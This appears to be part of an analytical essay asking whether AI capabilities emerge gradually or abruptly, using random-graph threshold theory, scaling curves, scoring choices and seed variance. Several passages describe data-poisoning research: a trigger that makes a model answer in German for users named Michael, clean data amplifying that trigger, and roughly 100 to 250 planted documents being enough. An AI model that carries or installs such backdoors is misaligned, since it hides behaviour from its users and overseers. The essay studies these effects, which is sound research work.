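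Clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to answer in German when the user's name was Michael. After training on 5,000 planted examples alone, the model never did so. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, with other names or none, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Extra training on the planted examples didn't have this effect.

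Their explanation is that the planted examples alone don't show whether the habit goes with the name or with the type of task. The clean examples contain the same task without the habit, which is evidence that the habit goes with the name.

With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the habit was strongest, at 59%, when 30% of the examples were planted. It disappeared when all or none of them were planted. More planted examples meant fewer clean ones, so this doesn't by itself contradict monotonicity. If the witness consists of enough examples of both kinds, a dataset at either extreme lacks part of it. Someone who looked for the cause only among the planted examples would then conclude that they were harmless.

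Clarke and colleagues did find one clear failure of monotonicity, in which adding unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. They also found a second way to produce the habit. A smaller, four-billion-parameter model learned it from 100,000 planted examples without any clean ones, and in one run it answered in German 74% of the time. So the same behaviour can have witnesses of quite different sizes and kinds. These experiments used only two language models, with four and eight billion parameters, so they don't show whether the number of examples needed would stay bounded at larger scales.

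### One success in many attempts

For some tasks, a single success is enough. A program that searches for software flaws, for example, may fail a thousand times and still succeed if one attempt produces a crash that anyone can reproduce. The elements are attempts, and one successful attempt is a witness. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

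1 − (1−q)ⁿ.

When q is small, going from 10% to 90% again takes about 22 times as many attempts. At q = 0.1%, that is an increase from about 105 to about 2,300.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) applies the same formula to passages that a language model has memorised. If a model produces a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ per attempt, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. The paper argues that such a passage shouldn't count as extractable. So a capability can have a gradual curve and still take too many attempts to see in practice.

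The same capability can look abrupt when plotted against the reliability of each step. Suppose an attempt has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a model makes 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success goes from 10% to 90% as the reliability of each step rises from 91.2% to 94.1%. For a single attempt, the range is 97.7% to 99.9%. Repeated attempts lower the reliability the model needs but leave the rise steep, because a witness still consists of 100 correct steps.

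In practice, attempts by the same model aren't independent. If the model doesn't recognise a certain kind of flaw, it may miss that flaw every time, so the curve can level off below 100%. Giving the model different tools or starting points can help, but the formula can't be used to predict how much. Someone also has to identify the successful attempts, and if checking a result is as hard as finding it, one correct answer among a thousand is of little use. The formula therefore gives good reason to expect a gradual curve when attempts are independent and easy to check, but much less reason to expect one in a real search for flaws.

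### Combining skills

Combining skills seems less likely to be local, because it may depend on how a model's skills fit together as a whole. In the theory of Nayak and Varshney, as we saw, the ability to combine two given skills has a coarse threshold, while the ability to combine most skills has a sharp one. The same calculation works for tasks that need more than two skills, which must all lie in the one large connected component. If each skill has c links on average, the share γ of skills in that component solves

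γ = 1 − e^(−cγ),

and the chance that m given skills are all in it is about γ^m.

For seven skills, this chance rises from 10% at c = 1.77 to 90% at c = 4.27, a window ratio of 2.4. The rise is only slightly steeper than for two skills, where the ratio is 2.6. For 100 skills the ratio is 1.8. The threshold is coarse for any fixed number of skills, even though the large component itself appears abruptly.

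The theory also predicts that accuracy can plateau on tasks that need both basic and advanced skills, because the advanced skills become connected only in larger models. Accuracy on such a task can rise, level off and rise again, so a plateau doesn't show that a capability has reached its limit. Nayak and Varshney illustrate this with calculated curves but don't test it on language models.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They invented a simple language with a grammar and rules about which properties each thing can have. For example, a man can walk, but a telephone can't. They trained models on sentences from this language and tracked their performance on several narrower tasks. Once a model had learned the grammar and the rules, its performance on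 these tasks suddenly began to improve.

To explain the timing, Lubana and colleagues use percolation, the study of when scattered links join into a large component. They represent the rules as a graph with things on one side, properties on the other and a link wherever a thing can have a property. If a random graph of this kind has a things and b properties, a large component appears once the number of links passes about

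√(ab).

With 1,000 things and 10,000 properties, a large connected component takes about 3,200 of the ten million possible links to form. Quadrupling the number of properties only doubles the links needed. If a model can infer the remaining rules from such a component, it doesn't have to see every valid combination. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts how the point of sudden improvement shifts when the structure of the data changes.

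This is better evidence for a global capability than a sudden rise alone, because a specific mechanism predicts where the rise occurs. But the experiment follows individual models as they see more data, and a sudden rise in one model doesn't show that the threshold is sharp. A single graph also gains its first triangle suddenly as edges are added, although the threshold for triangles is coarse. Evidence of a sharp threshold would have to come from training many models on languages of increasing size and finding that the point of improvement varies less, in relative terms, as the languages grow. It is also unclear whether a grammar with a few types of rule is a good guide to the skills that large language models combine.

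### Long tasks

When every step of a task must succeed, failure is local because a single error is enough to cause it. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 22.

If an agent can recover from mistakes, a smaller cut in the error rate is enough. The rate has to fall 7.3-fold if the agent can survive one error but not two, and only 2.3-fold if it can survive nine but not ten. Failure stays local as long as the number of errors an agent can survive doesn't grow with the length of the task. If that number grows in proportion to the length, the threshold becomes sharp. Better error correction could therefore make success on long tasks arrive more abruptly, as well as sooner.

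Recent measurements show that agents' error rates can be far from constant. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific investigations at several levels. Investigations at level L3 are longer than those at L2 but no harder at each stage. On one family of problems, which involves testing samples in groups, a model called Flash succeeded 96% of the time at L2 and only 6% at L3. If the failure rate per stage were constant, an L3 investigation would have to be about 69 times as long as an L2 one to produce that drop.

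Memory is a more likely cause. In the longer investigations, older records no longer fit in the text the model can see, so it can lose information even if it makes no mistake at any stage. Across all L3 problems, Flash succeeded in 27 of 252 attempts, while a reference solver succeeded 92% of the time, so the problems are mostly solvable. When the obstacle is a memory limit, success may depend on whether the whole record fits, and steadily lowering the error rate per step may make little difference until the limit changes.

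Failures at the hardest levels were mostly wrong final answers, not attempts that ran out of turns. A stronger model, Sol, succeeded in 71 of 84 sampled attempts across those levels, compared with 32 for Flash and 79 for the reference solver.

Reliability matters on short tasks too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions, the average fell to 85.8%. When one success was enough, all five reached 100%.

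These scores come from the same models and questions, and differ only in the rule for success. The first rule requires just one right answer, so a few extra tries hide most errors, while under the second, which requires every answer to be right, a single error means failure. Kelly and colleagues plot the gap between these scores for 12 models. All 12 scored at least 98.5% under the first rule, but their scores under the second ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

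If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. But real errors cluster by type of question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The benchmark also favours difficult cases, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had got wrong. Each question takes a single reply, so the results don't show how errors build up over a long task, or how often agents correct them.

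### The candidates compared

| Capability | Witness | Predicted curve | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a rare fact | Enough documents that state it | Coarse if the number needed stays bounded; steep if that number is large | Strong that more documents help; weak on how many one fact needs |
| Learning a body of facts from mixed data | At a fixed model size, a number of mentions per fact that grows with the training set | Sharp if the data outgrow the model; otherwise coarse but steep | Moderate: controlled experiments, mostly on artificial biographies |
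| Planted behaviour | Between 100 and 250 documents in one set of experiments; sometimes clean examples as well | Coarse but steep | Moderate: the number was nearly constant over a 20-fold range of model sizes, but other data can change the effect |
| One success in many attempts | One successful attempt | Coarse: 22 times as many attempts | Exact for independent attempts; weak for real searches for software flaws |
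| Combining a fixed number of skills | Chains of links that join the skills to the large component | Coarse: window ratio of 2.4 for seven skills | Weak: theory only |
| Combining most skills | No small witness | Sharp | Weak to moderate: theory, and small transformers trained on an artificial language |
| Long task with no recovery | Every correct step for success; one error for failure | Gradual as errors fall: a 22-fold cut | Moderate: the arithmetic is exact, but real errors cluster and agents sometimes recover |

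## Does gradual improvement show that a capability is local?

Friedgut's theorem and its extensions let us infer small witnesses from a gradual curve, but only when the curve shows the probability of a single yes-or-no property of a random set. Most published curves of AI progress plot something else, usually an average score over many questions, with one model at each size. Such a curve can rise gradually even if every capability tested has a sharp threshold.

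### Averages over many skills

Suppose each prediction a model makes depends on exactly one skill. The most common skill applies to 61% of predictions, the second to 15%, the third to 6.8%, and the kth to a share of 0.608/k². The model learns a skill once its training data contain 1,000 examples of it. Until then, every prediction that depends on that skill is wrong.

About 165,000 training examples are then enough for the model to learn the ten most common skills, leaving an error rate of 5.8%. With 16.5 million, it has learned about 100 skills and its error rate is 0.6%. It learns each skill abruptly, with a window ratio of 1.08, but the hundredth skill removes only 1% of the remaining error, so the overall curve looks smooth. Once the model has many skills, its error rate is close to 24.7/√D, where D is the number of training examples.

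If one example is enough to teach a skill, each skill's window ratio is 22 instead of 1.08. The overall error rate is then about 0.69/√D, so quadrupling the data still halves the error. If we plot the error rate against D divided by the number of examples each skill needs, the curves for the one-example and 1,000-example rules differ in height by only about 11%. Perfectly abrupt thresholds would give almost the same curve as the 1,000-example rule. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the overall curve about how abruptly the individual skills arrive.

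The same is true for other power laws. Let the kth skill apply to a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(a+1)), for some a > 0. The number of skills learned grows like D^(1/(a+1)), and the skills beyond the nth account for a share proportional to n^(−a). Hence

error rate ∝ D^(−a/(a+1)).

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this exponent for the case in which one example is enough. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) obtains the same exponent for any fixed number of examples, and points out that results scatter more widely around the curve when one example is enough. Repeated runs on different random training sets might therefore show something that the average curve does not.

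Averaging smooths a curve only if the thresholds are spread out. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data generated by several layers of equally frequent rules. A network learns all the rules at about the same training-set size, and the overall curve is S-shaped. By contrast, the steep step in Nayak and Varshney's calculated curves spreads over a wider range of model sizes when a task mixes levels of skill.

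### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues proposed that something like this happens in real networks. In their quantization model, prediction depends on many discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. If the quanta's frequencies of use follow a power law, the average loss (a measure of prediction error) also follows a power law as the network or its training set grows.

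Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether an odd number of three particular task bits are on. The most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each subtask, networks made little progress below a certain scale and succeeded above it, but the average loss over all the subtasks followed a smooth power law.

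*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for a simplified version. Each skill's strength follows an S-shaped curve over training time, and rarer skills follow the same curve more slowly. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, it grows from 10% to 90% of full strength while training time increases by a factor of 1.9, however rare the skill is. After fitting one constant to a network trained on a single skill, Nam and colleagues could predict when a network would learn each of five skills. The S-shaped curve describes how strong a skill is in one network, not the probability that a network learns it, so its width isn't a threshold window.

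The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens (words or parts of words) across the Pythia family of models. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Each of those tokens may depend on several quanta, or the models may learn gradually, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge could be the simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the model's weights affected the predictions. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24. Their theory predicted 1.08, which is within their estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more.

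Researchers still use the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law from it for training on limited text, assuming that repeating text doesn't supply new rare skills. But *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model usually treats skills as independent, and that the groups researchers find afterwards often don't correspond to recognisable skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a sudden improvement on a task can't show whether a network has learned one reusable computation or several partial ones.

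Separating the examples can reveal some of what an average hides. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) studied a model as it learned to add three-digit numbers. When the researchers grouped predictions by how the loss changed during training, the groups matched the positions of the digits. They then split each change in loss into parts due to different directions of change in the model's weights, which also revealed when the model learned to carry. So even the loss curve for a single prediction can combine several separate improvements.

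### The choice of score

The shape of a curve also depends on how researchers score the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 89% to 99.5%, a score that gives credit for each correct token rises by the same amount, while an all-or-nothing score rises from about 10% to 90%.

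Schaeffer and colleagues applied both kinds of scoring to the same answers from GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks. Accuracy on whole answers appeared to jump with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. When they used more test questions, they found that small models did better than chance even on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitable score.

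But all-or-nothing scoring can't by itself turn slow progress into a jump. As with the steps of a long task, raising exact-match accuracy from 10% to 90% requires a 22-fold cut in the loss per token, however long the answer is. At the rate the average loss fell in the Pythia models, a hundredfold increase in size would cut it by only about a third. If accuracy on a task goes from 10% to 90% over such an increase, the loss on that task must fall much faster than the average.

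Partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also question the strict definition of a jump in part of the BIG-Bench analysis, which required a score above 100 on a measure of abruptness. Four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5.

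Some jumps in performance still appear when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares accuracy on two multiple-choice tests with two other measures, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer and a squared-error score. All three began to improve at about the same training loss. But performance that rises abruptly as loss falls can rise gradually as models grow, because at the rate measured for Pythia, a 10% fall in loss requires about 3.6 times as many parameters.

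Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, analysed two sets of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, on six benchmarks each, and found no sharp jump on any of the twelve. But their data combined many model families. If a capability appears at different sizes in different families, the combined curve will be smooth even if each family has a jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It describes as an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

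Settling this dispute wouldn't show which capabilities are local, because choosing a score also means choosing a property. "All 20 tokens are right" and "at least 15 tokens are right" are different properties, and their witnesses may have different sizes. An average of token scores isn't a yes-or-no property, so it has no witnesses until we set a cutoff for success.

### Differences between training runs

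Experiments with many random seeds come closer to what the theorem requires, because they measure how often a model succeeds. In the addition experiments described earlier, models split into successes and failures, and the share of successes mostly rose gradually with size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size, so the standard error of that share is at most 3.5 percentage points. They varied the depth from 1 to 12 layers, and separately the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a component that controls which earlier tokens the model draws on.)

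All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the split. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously, and still found two groups. They also found two groups in their half-billion-parameter language model's loss on multiple-choice questions, where a statistical test rejected a single peak at the 0.1% level.

They found another split when models learned to turn English statements into questions. The question examples in the training data fitted two rules, a correct one based on sentence structure and a simpler one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. Other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of these favoured the correct rule, three-layer models typically scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied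 one rule consistently, and the seed affected which one they learned.

Each outcome is all or nothing while its probability changes gradually, as with random graphs at a coarse threshold. But a new seed doesn't change which training examples are present. A larger model also has more weights and so is a different structure, whereas Friedgut's theorem concerns a change in density within a structure of fixed size.

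Success can become gradually more common without any small witness. As an invented example, suppose each initial weight of a network is equally likely to be positive or negative, and training succeeds if the positive weights outnumber the negative ones by some required margin. If the required margin falls from 1.28 standard deviations to −1.28 as networks grow tenfold, the success rate rises gradually from 10% to 90%.

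But no small set of weights has much effect. In a network with a million weights and a success rate of 50%, making ten chosen weights positive raises the rate by only 0.4 percentage points. If we keep the network's size and margin fixed and vary the probability that a weight is positive, the threshold is sharp. The success rate rises from 10% to 90% as that probability rises from 49.94% to 50.06%.

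The share of models that succeed may not rise steadily with size. Zhao and colleagues also trained 250 models of each size to count, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. As they made the models wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The successful models kept improving with width, so accuracy dipped because fewer models succeeded.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of success inside the network. They compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue the sequence, while some smaller models never did. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%.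 The ability appeared abruptly during training, at a point that varied with the seed but came earlier on average in larger models.

Baherwani and colleagues then took a saved copy of a model from just before the jump and replaced the patterns of up to 16 attention heads with those from just after it. This recovered most of the improvement. In a loose sense, the heads are a booster, since changing a few components makes success much more likely. But the rest of the network had already received almost as much training as the model after the jump, so the result doesn't show that these heads would be enough alone. It also doesn't show how many training examples a model needs to form them. A capability could depend on a few attention heads and still require a large share of the training data.

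### Steep curves

A steep curve doesn't rule out a local property either. We saw that the window ratio for recall of a fact is only about 1.3 when a model needs 100 documents. Suppose researchers train models on random samples, each ten times the size of the last. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the whole window lies between two consecutive samples about 89% of the time. In those cases, the model trained on the smaller sample would almost certainly fail and the model trained on the larger one would almost certainly succeed.

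With only one model at each size, chance can also produce a jump. If the true success rate rises from 40% to 60% between two sizes, there is a 36% chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds. Michaud and colleagues, who had only one model of each size, mention chance as a possible explanation for the sudden drops they saw in the loss on single tokens.

### Evidence for small witnesses

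Experimenters could get better evidence by fixing a single test item and a rule for success, then training models on random subsets of the same pool of examples, with several seeds for each subset. Suppose half of all the models succeed. Two models trained on the same subset with different seeds will always get the same result if the examples alone determine success, but only half the time if the seed alone does. In the second case, no set of examples can be a witness, even if the success rate rises gradually with model size.

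If the examples do matter, the next step is to repeat the experiment with larger pools. As the pool grows, the window ratio stays about the same for the earlier example of three facts with interchangeable sources. For a capability that needs half of all the relevant documents, the ratio falls from 1.08 with 1,000 relevant documents to 1.008 with 100,000. A ratio that stays about the same is evidence of a coarse threshold, and researchers can then test for witnesses directly by adding small chosen sets of examples.

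Souly and colleagues' experiments with planted documents come closest to this, but model size mostly grew along with the data, so the experiments are less informative about a model of fixed size.
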